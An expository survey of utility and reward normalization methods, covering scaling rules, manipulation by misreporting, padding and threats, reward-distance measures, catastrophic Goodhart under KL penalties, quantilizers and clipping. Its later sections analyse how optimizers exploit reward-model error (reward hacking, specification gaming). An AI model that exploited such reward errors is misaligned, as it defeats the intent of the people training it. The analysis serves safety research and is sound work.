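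In Armstrong's next example, one option leads to a further choice among twenty and the other leads to no further choice. The branching option has a probability of 20/21 if we treat all final results as equally likely, and 1/2 if we toss a coin at the first step. If an objective assigns 1 to the branching option, whatever happens later, and 0 to the other, its standard deviation is 0.21 with equally likely results and 0.5 with the coin toss. Variance scaling therefore gives this objective 2.3 times as much influence in the first case as in the second.

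If complete policies are sampled, the probability of taking the branching option depends on how they are counted. A policy specifies what the agent would do at both steps, even if the second never arises, so there are 2 × 20 = 40 policies, and half of them take the branching option. The other 20 all behave identically, and merging them into one brings the probability back to 20/21.

Another problem is that when the set of options is infinite, an option's percentile rank can depend on how the options are described. A driver who can choose any speed from 20 to 100 km/h for a 100 km trip can equally be described as choosing a travel time from one to five hours. For someone who likes driving fast, 60 km/h has a percentile rank of 0.5 if speeds are uniformly distributed and 0.83 if travel times are.

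### Duplicate actions in the running example

Suppose someone adds 59 copies of O to the list of actions, each with the same utilities as O. The agent can't achieve anything new, but O and its copies now make up 60 of the 1,059 actions, or 5.7%. Because this is more than 5%, objective B's 95th percentile rises from about 95 to 10,000.

| Method | Objective B's unit | Choice between P and Q | Choice among all three |
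|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 10,000, unchanged | P, unchanged | P, unchanged |
| Standard deviation | From 316 to 2,300 | P, unchanged | O, unchanged |
| Percentile spread | From about 90 to about 10,000 | From Q to P | From O to P |
| Percentile spread with clipping | From about 90 to about 10,000 | From Q to P | From Q to P |
| Percentile rank | None | Q, unchanged | Q, unchanged |

Under percentile-spread scaling, O wins when it is one action in a thousand but loses when it is more common. Extra copies of O make B's unit about 110 times larger but raise A's only from 90 to 95, so B loses nearly all its influence.

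The change is also abrupt. B's 95th percentile is 100 with 51 copies and 10,000 with 52. The standard deviation grows more gradually, but about 75 copies would make P the winner under variance scaling too. This matters even if nobody pads the list deliberately, because copies can arise by accident.

Copies do no harm if they share the original's probability, and in *Intertheoretic utility comparison examples*, Armstrong accepts that sensitivity to copies is less of a problem if the options come with a probability measure. But the utilities alone can't supply the probabilities, because somebody still has to decide what counts as a copy. Merging actions that have equal utilities under every objective would remove exact copies of O, but not 59 variants worth 9,999, 9,998 and so on, which would have almost the same effect. Adding an objective that distinguished between the exact copies would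 also make them separate actions again.

### Policies, credences and priors

In *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, Armstrong used a uniform distribution over deterministic policies by default, because a policy is what the agent really controls. He also suggested that a policy's probability might depend on its complexity.

Most policies drawn from a uniform distribution are arbitrary mixtures of good and bad choices. In the earlier example of an agent who scores a point for each right action in 100 situations, the 5th and 95th percentiles are about 42 and 58 points. A policy that gets 90 situations right is eight standard deviations above the mean. The scale then depends on differences between policies that no competent agent would follow.

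An agent could instead weight each option by her current credence that she will face it, but then the scale would change as she learns. Under variance scaling, she would choose P over Q while her credence that she would face O was one in a thousand. If she then learned that she would never face O, objective B's standard deviation would fall from 316 to 29 and she would switch to Q, although O was not on offer in either choice.

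*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* adds that the agent's own choices would also shift the scale, so she might have to choose one option knowing that she would then wish she had chosen the other. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord concede that variation over time might not seem so bad, since the scale already varies between people with different credences. They still count these conflicts as a significant extra problem, which is why they prefer the agent's fundamental prior.

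The prior stays fixed, but it is hard to identify. If any coherent prior is permissible, an agent's prior is just a fact about her psychology, and two people who now hold the same beliefs could use different scales because they started with different priors. If rationality constrains the prior, someone has to work out what the constraints are.

To compare utilities between people, we also have to decide whose prior to use. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord reply that adding up different people's preferences already requires a single set of probabilities. They cite John Broome's point that if people disagree about probabilities, society's preferences can't both be coherent and respect every unanimous preference. Their reply shows that variance scaling adds no new difficulty, but it doesn't settle which prior to use.

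Another approach restricts the distribution to the Pareto frontier, as Gonczarowski and Segev do for the range. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give the example of Abdullah, who is choosing between grant proposals and is unsure whether only humans or all sentient creatures matter morally.

| Proposal | Value if all species matter | Value if only humans matter |
|---|---|---|
| Cash transfers | 10 | 10 |
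| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Eradicating a disease | 15 | 9 |
| Migraine experiments on rats | −50 | 0 |

If Abdullah finds the two views equally likely and only the first three proposals arrive, variance scaling selects the disease project. If the rat experiments arrive too, the standard deviation of the all-species view rises from about 4 to 28, and variance scaling selects the cash transfers instead. The experiments change the choice even though they were never a serious candidate, since they are no better than the leaflets on either view and far worse on one.

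Greaves and Cotton-Barratt note that this can also happen under broad scaling, and that measuring variance only among options on the frontier would prevent it. That restriction does not solve the duplicate problem, though, because every copy of O is on the frontier.

### The random dictator

Armstrong objected more fundamentally that a random policy includes options that no objective would ever favour. His 2019 proposal replaces it with a random dictator, who picks one objective with probability equal to its weight and then follows that objective's optimal policy. If πᵢ* is the optimal policy for objective i and pᵢ is the objective's weight, then

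random-dictator policy = πᵢ* with probability pᵢ

unit for uᵢ = E[uᵢ under πᵢ*] − E[uᵢ under the random-dictator policy]

The rat experiments do not affect this baseline, because neither view ranks them first. Adding copies of an objective's top-ranked action does not affect it either, since the copies do not make that objective more likely to be picked. The method is a collective normalization because each objective's unit depends on the other objectives and their weights.

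The random dictator sets only the scale, so the final choice can be an action that it would never take. In Armstrong's example, each of n objectives assigns 1 to its own favourite, ½ to a shared compromise and 0 to everything else. The objectives have equal weight, so they have equal units. With five objectives, the compromise scores 2.5 times as much as any favourite and is chosen.

If the random-dictator policy is optimal for some objective, that objective's unit is zero and the formula fails. But this happens only if every other objective's optimal policy is also optimal for that one, so the agent can satisfy it fully and use the other objectives to choose among the policies that are optimal for it. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt note a different problem with ties. The random dictator is not well defined if an objective has several optimal policies to which the other objectives assign different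 values. An absolutist theory that permits most actions equally has this problem.

Armstrong's main worry was double counting. In a choice between P and Q, suppose P scores 10 points higher under objective A, which has weight 0.6, and Q scores 20 points higher under objective B, which has weight 0.4. The random dictator picks Q 40% of the time, so A's unit is 0.4 × 10 = 4. It picks P 60% of the time, so B's unit is 0.6 × 20 = 12. After scaling and weighting, P's lead under A is 0.6 × 10/4 = 1.5, and Q's lead under B is 0.4 × 20/12 = 0.67.

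A's weight is 1.5 times B's, but its influence is 2.25 times B's, or 1.5 squared. The higher weight counts twice, once in the sum and once in the unit, because it brings the baseline closer to A's favourite. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the ratio of influence would be 81 to 1 instead of 9 to 1. The same happens if ten objectives have equal weight and nine of them agree.

Armstrong considered some repairs but found that they all had problems with continuity. For example, leaving the weights out of the final sum gives the right ratio for two objectives, but with three, an objective whose weight is almost zero keeps a substantial influence, which suddenly vanishes when the weight reaches zero.

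### One decision or all of them

Narrow scaling, which sets a new scale for each decision, seems to make the distribution easier to choose. The agent can treat the options in front of her as equally likely and ignore everything else. The price, as with Lockhart's principle, is cyclical choices. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord's proof for narrow methods in general uses this example:

| Option | Theory R, credence 0.4 | Theory S, credence 0.3 | Theory T, credence 0.3 |
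|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Y | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Z | 2 | 1 | 0 |

With only two options, every narrow method scales the gap between them to the same size for all theories, so the choice becomes a vote weighted by credence. These pairwise votes can form a cycle. For example, Y can beat X by 0.7 to 0.3 and Z can beat Y by 0.7 to 0.3, while X beats Z by 0.6 to 0.4.

When all three options are available, each theory's values are 0, 1 and 2 in some order, so the theories have the same unit. The expected values are 0.9 for X, 1.0 for Y and 1.1 for Z. The agent chooses Z from the full set, but if Y is removed, she switches to X. If she kept the same unit for every decision, she would prefer Z to Y and Y to X throughout.

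Broad scaling avoids the cycle but requires more probabilities. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord prefer to average the variance over decisions, which means the agent needs a prior probability for every set of options she might face. They reject the simpler approach of pooling all conceivable options into one large set, because an option's value can depend on what else is available. For example, saving one person may be permissible when that is all the agent can do, but wrong when she could just as easily save two.

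### Learning the size of the universe

A fixed broad scale can also produce strange results when the agent learns something important. Wei Dai, who had described the problem in 2014, raised it with Armstrong in a comment on *Best utility normalisation method to date?*. Suppose an agent scales total utilitarianism while she is uncertain how many lives the universe can support, and later finds out. She will devote almost all her efforts to total utilitarianism if the universe is larger than she expected, and almost none if it is smaller.

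Suppose there is a 99% chance of a small universe, where total utilitarianism has 1 unit of value at stake, and a 1% chance of a large one, where it has a million. Average utilitarianism has 1 unit at stake in both. Total utilitarianism's expected stakes are about 10,000, so scaling divides its utilities by that number. Its stakes then become 0.0001 if the universe is small and 100 if it is large. The two theories now have equal expected stakes, but once the agent learns the universe's size, average utilitarianism dominates if it is small and total utilitarianism dominates if it is large.

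One could defend this as a fair trade, since total utilitarianism loses influence in small universes but gains it in large ones, where more is at stake according to the theory. In *Beyond Astronomical Waste*, Dai (2018) describes the argument that total utilitarians should have made such a deal beforehand, so they might now act as if they had. But Dai acknowledges that a total utilitarian may not accept this argument. An agent in a small universe would have to nearly ignore a theory she still finds plausible, because the universe might have been large.

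Armstrong replied that the agent could scale each theory separately for each possible size of the universe. In the example, she would divide total utilitarianism's values by 1 in the small universe and by a million in the large one, so its stakes would be 1 in both. He noticed a drawback, because dividing by a different number in each case changes the theory's expected utilities by more than a constant factor.

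Separate scaling can reverse a theory's ranking of policies. Suppose one policy secures the full unit of value if the universe is small and nothing if it is large. Another secures a tenth of the available value if the universe is large and nothing if it is small. Under total utilitarianism, the first policy is worth 0.99 and the second is worth 0.01 × 100,000 = 1,000. After separate scaling, the first is still worth 0.99, but the second is worth only 0.001. Armstrong asked whether there was an obvious improvement and left the question open.

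Dai's objection applies to the fundamental prior because that prior never changes. An agent who used her current credences instead would rescale total utilitarianism after learning the size of the universe, but her earlier and later choices would then conflict in ways that the fundamental prior avoids.

### Coverage distributions in reward comparison

The same dependence appears when researchers compare reward functions in reinforcement learning. A reward function assigns a number to each transition (a state, an action and the next state). To test whether a program has learned the right reward, researchers need a measure of distance between reward functions that ignores their units.

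Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed such a measure, called EPIC. It first removes potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′. Here Φ assigns a number to each state, and γ is the discount applied to future rewards. Shaping leaves the optimal policies unchanged. To remove it, EPIC replaces the reward R(s, a, s′) with

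R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

where the capital letters are random states and actions. If shaping lowers every reward for leaving state s by some amount, it also lowers the average reward for leaving s, and subtracting that average cancels the change.

EPIC then draws transitions from a coverage distribution and computes the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2). Computing a correlation divides each reward by its standard deviation, so this is variance scaling with the coverage distribution as the reference distribution. The distance equals half the root-mean-square difference between the two rewards after each is shifted to a mean of zero and scaled.

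Gleave and colleagues tested how much the coverage distribution matters in a simulated maze, where a program has to move around a wall to reach a goal. They collected transitions from a random policy, an expert policy and a mixture of the two. They designed a reward called Mirage, which matches the true reward except near one out-of-the-way state, where it is higher than at the goal. The table gives each reward's distance from the true one, and the true return of a policy trained on it.

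| Reward | Random policy | Expert policy | Mixture | True return after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from reward labels | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

Training on the true reward gave a return of −5.2. For the learned rewards, the distances varied by less than a factor of two and the ranking never changed. But under the random and expert policies, Mirage seemed closer to the true reward than either learned reward in the table, although training on it gave a terrible policy. The random policy rarely reaches the mirage state, and the expert reaches it even less often. The mixture does reach it, because the expert gets around the wall and the random policy strays from the goal.

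Gleave and colleagues recommend broad coverage of plausible transitions. They prove that the return a program loses by optimizing one reward instead of another is at most proportional to the EPIC distance times a constant K. K must be large enough that no transition is more than K times as likely under the optimal policies as under the coverage distribution. With 100 states and 4 actions, a uniform distribution over all 100 × 4 × 100 conceivable transitions guarantees only that a K of 40,000 is enough. If each action has only one possible result in each state, a uniform distribution over the 400 possible transitions lowers this to 400.

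EPIC can also be inaccurate because its first step picks states independently, and so includes impossible transitions. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues point out in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) that a learned reward can be wrong about transitions unlike those in its training data. Their alternative, DARD, uses transitions that are closer to being physically possible. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos argue in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) that both measures are still highly sensitive to missing data, because the averages in the first step can be far off when a sample contains only a small share of the transitions. To compensate, they add terms to the adjustment.

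*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) describes a family of distances between rewards that need not use a coverage distribution. To compare two rewards, a STARC distance first removes shaping and other differences that don't affect how each reward ranks policies, then divides each result by a measure of its size. The size can be the exact gap between the expected returns of the best and worst policies, which is range scaling over policies. Skalse and colleagues prove that every STARC distance gives both an upper and a lower limit on the worst-case loss, measured as a share of that gap. EPIC gives neither, partly because a reward can vary greatly across transitions even if all policies earn nearly the same return.

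The choice of unit still affects how closely a distance tracks the actual loss. Skalse and colleagues tested 223 distances on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments. EPIC had a correlation of 0.78 with the actual loss, while a STARC distance with the same kind of unit reached 0.86. Using average absolute size instead of root-mean-square size raised this to 0.87. The correlation fell to 0.05 when they kept EPIC's adjustment for shaping but based both the unit and the final comparison on the largest values.

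In large environments, STARC distances also rely on sampling, which can introduce large errors. Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of about 0.9 between two equivalent rewards in a simulated robot-arm task, although the true distance was 0. They estimated 1.7 between the reward and its exact opposite, and the overall ranking was still as expected. Nyanhongo and colleagues add that the STARC distances that performed best require estimates of a policy's long-term value, which take much more computation than EPIC's averages. Using the exact range avoids the need for a distribution, but it requires finding the best and worst policies for each reward, which is the kind of training that comparing rewards directly was meant to avoid.

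## Extreme outcomes and strategic manipulation

Under several scaling methods, the rarer an action is in the reference distribution, the further it can stand out. Suppose an action has probability p and a value d above the mean. The other actions must then average dp/(1 − p) below the mean to balance it, so the variance is at least

p × d² + (1 − p) × (dp/(1 − p))² = d² × p/(1 − p)

As mentioned for variance scaling, d therefore cannot exceed √((1 − p)/p) standard deviations. The action reaches this limit when all the others have the same value.

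Suppose the unit is the mean absolute difference between two random draws, and let D be the action's distance from the average of the other actions. The two draws include this action exactly once with probability 2p(1 − p), and when they do, they differ by at least D on average. The unit is therefore at least 2p(1 − p)D, so D is at most 1/(2p(1 − p)) units.

Percentile-spread scaling has no such limit for an action with a probability below 5%, as O showed in the running example.

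| Method | Limit | p = 0.1 | p = 0.001 | p = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Percentile rank | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Percentile spread with clipping | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Standard deviation | √((1 − p)/p) | 3 | 31.6 | 1,000 |
| Mean absolute difference | 1/(2p(1 − p)) | 5.6 | 500 | 500,000 |
| Percentile spread | None if p is below 5% | 1 | None | None |

Objective B has a weight of 0.4 in the running example, so a one-in-a-thousand action can gain at most 0.4 from B under range scaling, but 12.6 under variance scaling and 200 under the mean absolute difference.

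### Actions that the sample never contained

These limits apply only if the action was used to calculate the unit. An optimizer searches for high values instead of drawing at random, so it can find actions that no realistic sample would include. For example, if a sample of 100 actions doesn't include O, B's estimated standard deviation is about 29, and O is 344 standard deviations above the mean instead of 31.5.

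Calculating the unit exactly doesn't help much when there are many policies. If there are 2¹⁰⁰ equally likely policies, each has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰, so the limit under variance scaling is about 10¹⁵ standard deviations.

Only exact range scaling, clipping and percentile rank still limit what the optimizer can gain. The exact range already includes the best action that any search could find. With percentile rank, an action that beats the whole sample has an estimated rank of 1, however good it is, but this also means that all such actions are tied.

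### Misreporting an objective

So far, everyone has reported their utilities honestly. Suppose instead Anna reports objective A and Ben reports objective B, and each wants the best result by their own true utilities. Aziz notes that normalization prevents the simplest trick, multiplying all of one's utilities by a million. But Anna and Ben can still lie about the relative sizes of the gaps between their utilities.

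Under range scaling, a person can benefit from exaggerating the middle options. Honest reports lead to P, which is worth 40 to Ben. He prefers Q, which is worth 60 to him, so he reports that Q is worth 10,000 and P is worth nothing. Q then scores 0.42 + 0.40 = 0.82 and beats P, which scores 0.48. Anna can respond by reporting P as her best action and Q as her worst. P then wins by 0.6 to 0.4 because her objective has more weight, and the reports no longer indicate how much either of them cares.

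Smith (2005) proves a similar result for range voting, in which voters score every candidate on a fixed scale and the highest total wins. If the candidates can be ordered so that each has a far better chance of winning than the next, a voter loses almost nothing by giving every candidate either the maximum or the minimum score.

Percentile-spread scaling rewards a different kind of misreporting. Suppose O is worth 110 to Ben instead of 10,000. He reports that utility truthfully but divides his utilities for the other 999 actions by ten before reporting them.

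| Method | Choice with Ben's honest report | Choice after his lie |
|---|---|---|
| Range | Q | P |
| Standard deviation | Q | O |
| Percentile spread | Q | O |
| Percentile spread with clipping | Q | Q |
| Percentile rank | Q | Q |

The lie shrinks the gap between Ben's 5th and 95th percentiles from 90 to 9, so O's scaled value rises from 1.2 to 12.2. Ben could raise it without limit by dividing by a larger number, while under variance scaling it could not get much above 31.6. Under range scaling, the lie backfires because O sets the top of Ben's range, so playing down the other actions only weakens his preference for Q over P.

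This lie doesn't affect percentile rank because it leaves the order of Ben's actions unchanged, but a false ordering can. Q beats P by only 0.66 to 0.64, and Anna can reverse this by reporting that 34 actions she likes less than Q fall between Q and P.

In *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, Armstrong claims that this problem is unavoidable. No normalization, individual or collective, can be immune to lying if it always chooses from the Pareto frontier and no single objective always determines the choice. His claim resembles a theorem that Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s, that a deterministic voting rule is either a dictatorship or open to strategic voting if at least three options can win.

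Choosing a dictator at random removes the incentive to lie, since Anna's report matters only if the draw picks her, and then she does best by telling the truth. But Armstrong warns in *Best utility normalisation method to date?* that his normalization based on the random dictator can still be manipulated. A commenter on the post described how someone might give up a little utility to damage the other objectives' scales.

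For example, suppose Anna's weight is 0.4 and Ben's is 0.6, and Q beats P when those are the only two actions. A third action is worth 79 to Anna, one point less than P, and −940 to Ben. If Anna claims that it is worth 81 to her, the random dictator picks it instead of P 40% of the time. This raises Ben's unit, the gap between his best result and the random dictator's, from 8 to 400. His preference for Q over P then counts for so little after scaling that P wins.

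Variance scaling somewhat resists lying, but only if the person reporting doesn't know what the others want, as the earlier argument for it assumed. Suppose Ben learns that the choice will be between P and Q. He can report 1 for Q, −1 for P and 0 for everything else. The standard deviation of this report is only 0.045, so Q's lead is 44.7 standard deviations, compared with 0.06 if he reports honestly. Under range scaling, no lie can produce a lead greater than 1. A well-informed person can therefore gain the most by lying under the methods that let rare actions stand out furthest.

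### Padding the action list

Someone who controls the list of actions can manipulate the scale without misreporting any utilities. Adding copies of O can raise B's standard deviation or percentile spread, which helps Anna if the choice is between P and Q. Accidental duplicates can have the same effect.

Those copies don't affect percentile rank, but other additions can. Suppose Anna's ally adds 34 actions worth 75 to her and nothing to Ben. They rank between Q and P for Anna and below both for Ben. P's lead in Anna's ordering grows from 100 places to 134, while Q's lead in Ben's stays at 200. Since 0.6 × 134 is slightly more than 0.4 × 200, P now wins, even though none of the new actions could have won.

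These additions do not affect range scaling because they lie within both ranges. A manipulator can change the range by adding a single action, but it has to be more extreme than any already on the list. Fixing the list before anyone knows which options will be available would make both kinds of padding harder.

### Threats

The extreme action can be one with a terrible outcome. Suppose O is not on the list, so Q beats P under all these methods. An outsider who wants P then arranges for an action T, worth 0 to Anna, to be disastrous for Ben. Nobody would choose T, but its presence increases Ben's unit, and P wins once his unit is more than a third larger than Anna's.

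| Unit | T's value to Ben at which P overtakes Q |
|---|---|
| Mean − min | −17 |
| Range | −33 |
| Standard deviation | −760 |
| Mean absolute difference | −5,550 |
| Max − mean | −16,600 |
| Percentile spread | No value is low enough |

Victims of extortion normally give in to avoid the harm, but here Ben loses influence even if he ignores the threat and nobody carries it out. The table supports Armstrong's suspicion that range scaling invites extortion. It also favours his preferred unit, the gap between the maximum and the mean, over the other units that respond to T. But that unit is vulnerable to temptation instead, since an added action worth only 117 to Ben would have the same effect.

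Range scaling gives some protection against empty threats. Replying to a comment, Armstrong pointed out that the range concerns the expected utilities of policies, not the worst thing that could happen. If there is only a 1% chance that the outsider would carry out the threat, the threatened harm must be about a hundred times larger to have the same effect as a certain harm. This protection is weak if nothing limits the harm that the outsider can threaten.

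### Heavy-tailed reward error

Extreme values can also lead an optimizer to bad choices even when nobody is lying. Developers often train a language model to produce outputs that score highly on a reward model, a second program that predicts human ratings. Its predictions have errors, so developers usually penalize the trained model for moving away from the reference policy. The penalty is proportional to the KL divergence, the average of ln(P/Q) over the trained model's outputs, where P and Q are an output's probabilities under the trained model and the reference policy, respectively.

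Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that a KL penalty can fail if the reference policy's outputs have heavy-tailed rewards. For any target reward, some policy exceeds it on average with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy.

Suppose the rewards of a reference policy's outputs have a Pareto distribution with minimum 1 and α = 2, so their mean is 2. One output in 100 million has a reward above 10,000, and the average reward of these outputs is 20,000. A policy that produces them one time in a thousand, and otherwise behaves like the reference policy, has an average reward of about 22. Its KL divergence from the reference policy is only about 0.01. If we raise the threshold to a million and the policy exceeds it one time in 100,000, the average reward stays the same but the divergence falls to 0.00015.

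With an exponential distribution, raising the threshold does not reduce the divergence needed for a given gain. The divergence depends on the logarithm of how rare the extreme outputs are, and here that logarithm grows in proportion to the reward. A gain of 10 obtained this way therefore requires a divergence of about 10, however high the threshold is. For a Pareto distribution, the logarithm grows much more slowly than the reward, so the required divergence shrinks as the threshold rises.

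A heavy tail is dangerous when it comes from the error. Kwa and colleagues write the reward as U = V + X, where V is the output's true utility and X is the error. If V has a light tail, a policy with a tiny KL divergence from the reference policy cannot have much more true utility than the reference policy, so almost all of its extra reward must be error. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

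The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and divergence would both grow, in which case true utility could still improve. They worry more about training that holds the divergence near a fixed value. True utility is then limited, and once the reward is very large, the policy can gain more reward from severe errors than from good outputs.

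They also prove that if V and X are independent and both have light tails, and V has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty lets true utility grow without limit.

It matters a great deal whether the error is independent of true utility, V. Suppose V has a standard normal distribution, and the error is zero except when V is between −1 and 1, where it is normal with a variance of 4. Both tails are light, and the error averages zero at every level of V. But almost every output with a very high reward has mediocre true utility and a large error, so the average true utility of the highest-scoring outputs tends to 0.

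Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models to see which case applies in practice. Scores from the first, based on Pythia 1.4B, were approximately normally distributed across 30,000 sequences of random tokens. Scores from the second, Starling 7B, were ambiguous on random tokens but approximately normal on 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model.

Random samples reveal little about the far tail, so Kwa and colleagues also searched for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best one scored 2.24, compared with 0.33 for the chat model's ordinary outputs. The chat model would produce it with a probability of about 10⁻⁵⁸². A policy that used it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13 from the chat model but gain only about 0.02 in average reward. This is evidence against a dangerous tail, although a stronger search might find a worse sequence.

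Later work has not found naturally heavy tails of this kind either. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) report that widely used open reward models often look light-tailed on familiar kinds of prompts. They therefore created heavy tails by raising the absolute value of each reward to the 6th, 8th or 10th power and keeping its sign. They trained a small language model on these rewards and judged the results with a stronger reward model. Under a KL penalty, training became unstable, and higher training rewards did not reliably bring higher scores from the stronger model.

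The transformation preserves the order of the rewards, so it would not have changed their percentile ranks. Zhang and colleagues instead tried changing the penalty to Rényi divergence, which raises the ratio P/Q to a power before averaging and so penalizes very large ratios more heavily. Training was smoother with higher powers. They also prove that a fixed limit on this divergence limits the gain in reward if the tail shrinks at least as fast as e^(−x^θ) for some positive θ. That condition allows some heavy tails but excludes power laws such as the Pareto.

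*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) estimated the reward tail separately for 500 prompts and found that it ranged from light to heavy. However, it scaled all rewards to lie between 0 and 1 and used "heavy" in a different sense, to mean that many responses were close to the maximum. The result is therefore not evidence of the extreme errors in the theorem.

### Quantilizers

In the Pareto example, the policy makes some outputs 100,000 times more likely than they are under the reference policy, but this barely increases the KL divergence. Jessica Taylor's quantilizer directly limits how much more likely any action can become. It ranks actions by expected utility, takes the top share q of the reference distribution, and picks an action from that share at random, in proportion to the reference probabilities. If q is 1, it samples from the whole reference distribution, and as q approaches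 0, it approaches always choosing the best action in the distribution.

A quantilizer needs only ranks. No order-preserving change to the utilities affects it, however heavy it makes the tail.

It also limits the damage from harms that the utility function leaves out. Let D(a) be an action's reference probability and S(a) the probability that the quantilizer picks it. Restricting the choice to the top share q makes an action at most 1/q times as likely, so S(a) ≤ D(a)/q. If every action has a hidden cost c(a) that is never negative, then

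expected cost = Σ S(a) × c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a) × c(a)

The quantilizer's expected cost is therefore at most 1/q times that of a random reference action. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives limits of 10 times for the top 10% and 100 times for the top 1% as examples.

Suppose O causes a harm of 1,000 that objective B omits, and no other action causes any harm. A random action has an expected harm of 1. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 picks randomly from the ten best actions under B, so it takes O one time in ten and has an expected harm of 100, exactly the limit. An agent that maximizes B always takes O, so its expected harm is 1,000.

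Taylor also proved that no other strategy offers a better guarantee if the hidden costs could fall on any action, because an adversary could put all the cost on whichever action a strategy favours most relative to the reference distribution. *when to use quantilization* notes that a maximizer with a penalty for unusual actions has no comparable guarantee, because it still tends to choose a single action.

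Ranking actions by objective A isn't enough to choose q, because the designer also has to measure hidden harm in the same unit as A. If a random reference action has an expected hidden harm of k, a quantilizer for A guarantees a net value of at least 100 − 50q − k/q, where 100 − 50q is the average utility of the top share q. This bound is highest when q = √(k/50). For k = 0.5, the best q is 0.1 and the guarantee is 90, compared with 49.5 for imitation (q = 1). If k is 50 or more, imitation is best. With several objectives, the designer also has to scale and add them before ranking the actions, so a quantilizer still needs a common scale.

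The guarantee also depends on hidden effects being mostly harmful. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that the guarantee disappears if actions can have unlimited hidden benefits as well as unlimited hidden costs. The benefits and costs could cancel out in the reference distribution, but the quantilizer could discard the beneficial actions and keep the harmful ones. In that case, only exact imitation is safe. If hidden costs are limited but hidden benefits are not, either imitation or plain maximization gives the best guarantee.

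Carey tested quantilizers on three simple control tasks and games with misleading rewards. In one, a program controlling a simulated one-legged robot earned reward for leaning forward, although the real aim was to keep moving. Quantilizers trained on the best human demonstrations did better on the real aim than reinforcement learning in all three tasks. But they clearly beat imitation only in the robot task, with q = 0.01, and did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. One of those two, a pinball game, was the only task that met the conditions of Taylor's guarantee. Carey notes that the programs only approximated true quantilizers, so their results need not match the theory.

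*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) studies agents that observe a false reward in some states. Its guarantees for quantilizers are weak, but under mild assumptions they rule out the worst possible result, which ordinary reinforcement learning may not avoid.

Repeated use weakens the protection. If an agent makes ten separate decisions with q = 0.1, a particular sequence of actions can become 10¹⁰ times as likely as under the reference distribution. MIRI reports that Taylor found quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

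*Embedded Agency* (2019) raises further practical objections. It is unclear where a trustworthy reference distribution would come from or how anyone would estimate its expected cost. Lowering q seems to improve performance until the approach fails, perhaps suddenly. A quantilizer also has no particular reason to build successors that are quantilizers.

### The costs and benefits of clipping

Clipping removes any incentive to push an objective beyond the limit. If the rewards in the Pareto example are clipped at 100, producing outputs above 10,000 one time in a thousand raises the average by less than 0.1 rather than by 20. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart.

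Clipping each reward and clipping the average reward can have different effects. If the designer applies a function with an upper limit to the average reward and subtracts a KL penalty, rare, enormous rewards can still bring the function's output close to its limit with almost no KL divergence from the reference policy. Kwa and colleagues show that all near-optimal policies then have about as much true utility as the reference policy.

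Clipping rewards limits the size of their errors, but an optimizer can still favour outputs with errors within that limit. In experiments by Hsu and colleagues, all rewards were between 0 and 1, and a program picked the highest-scoring of up to 1,024 responses. As the number of responses grew, the reward kept rising, but true performance typically began to fall at some point.

The main drawback of clipping is that it hides real differences between outcomes. Kwa and colleagues give the example of an agent that trades stocks, since financial returns have heavy tails. Suppose a trading strategy gains 1 on 99% of days and loses 1,000 on the rest. It loses about 9 a day on average, but if rewards are clipped between −1 and 1, it seems to gain 0.98 a day, which encourages the agent to accept the rare large losses that its owner most needs it to avoid.

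Clipping one end of the range can therefore be reasonable even when clipping the other would be reckless. A designer who suspects that very high scores are errors could set an upper limit without a lower one. The trading agent's losses would then still count in full, although a false report of a disaster could still distort its decisions.

We can judge a limit by how much trust in reported values it implies. Suppose an action with a reported value of 10,000 is worth either that much or nothing. Clipping the value at 100 gives the action the same expected value as believing the report with 1% probability. For a reported value of a million, the implied probability is 0.01%. A limit of 100 is sensible if larger reports become less credible in proportion to their size, but too strict for an action like O, whose value is known to be real.

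## Reward normalization in reinforcement learning

Clipping has long been a simple way to handle reward scale in reinforcement learning. The highest possible scores in classic Atari games range from 10 in Surround to 89 million in VideoPinball, according to *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks* (Sullivan, Huang and colleagues, 2023). To train on all of these games with the same settings, researchers have typically limited the reward at each step to 1, which makes every nonzero reward count equally. Dividing rewards by a statistic instead preserves the difference between large and small rewards.

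### Step size and exploration

Multiplying a reward by a positive number does not change which policy is best, but it can change what a program learns. The program improves its policy through many small adjustments, each proportional to the reward, so multiplying the reward by 100 is like taking steps 100 times as large. This can make learning unstable, while dividing the reward by 100 can make learning very slow. Adam, a widely used optimizer, largely solves this problem when the scale is constant, because multiplying all of its inputs by the same number leaves its steps unchanged (Hou, 2026, *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*).

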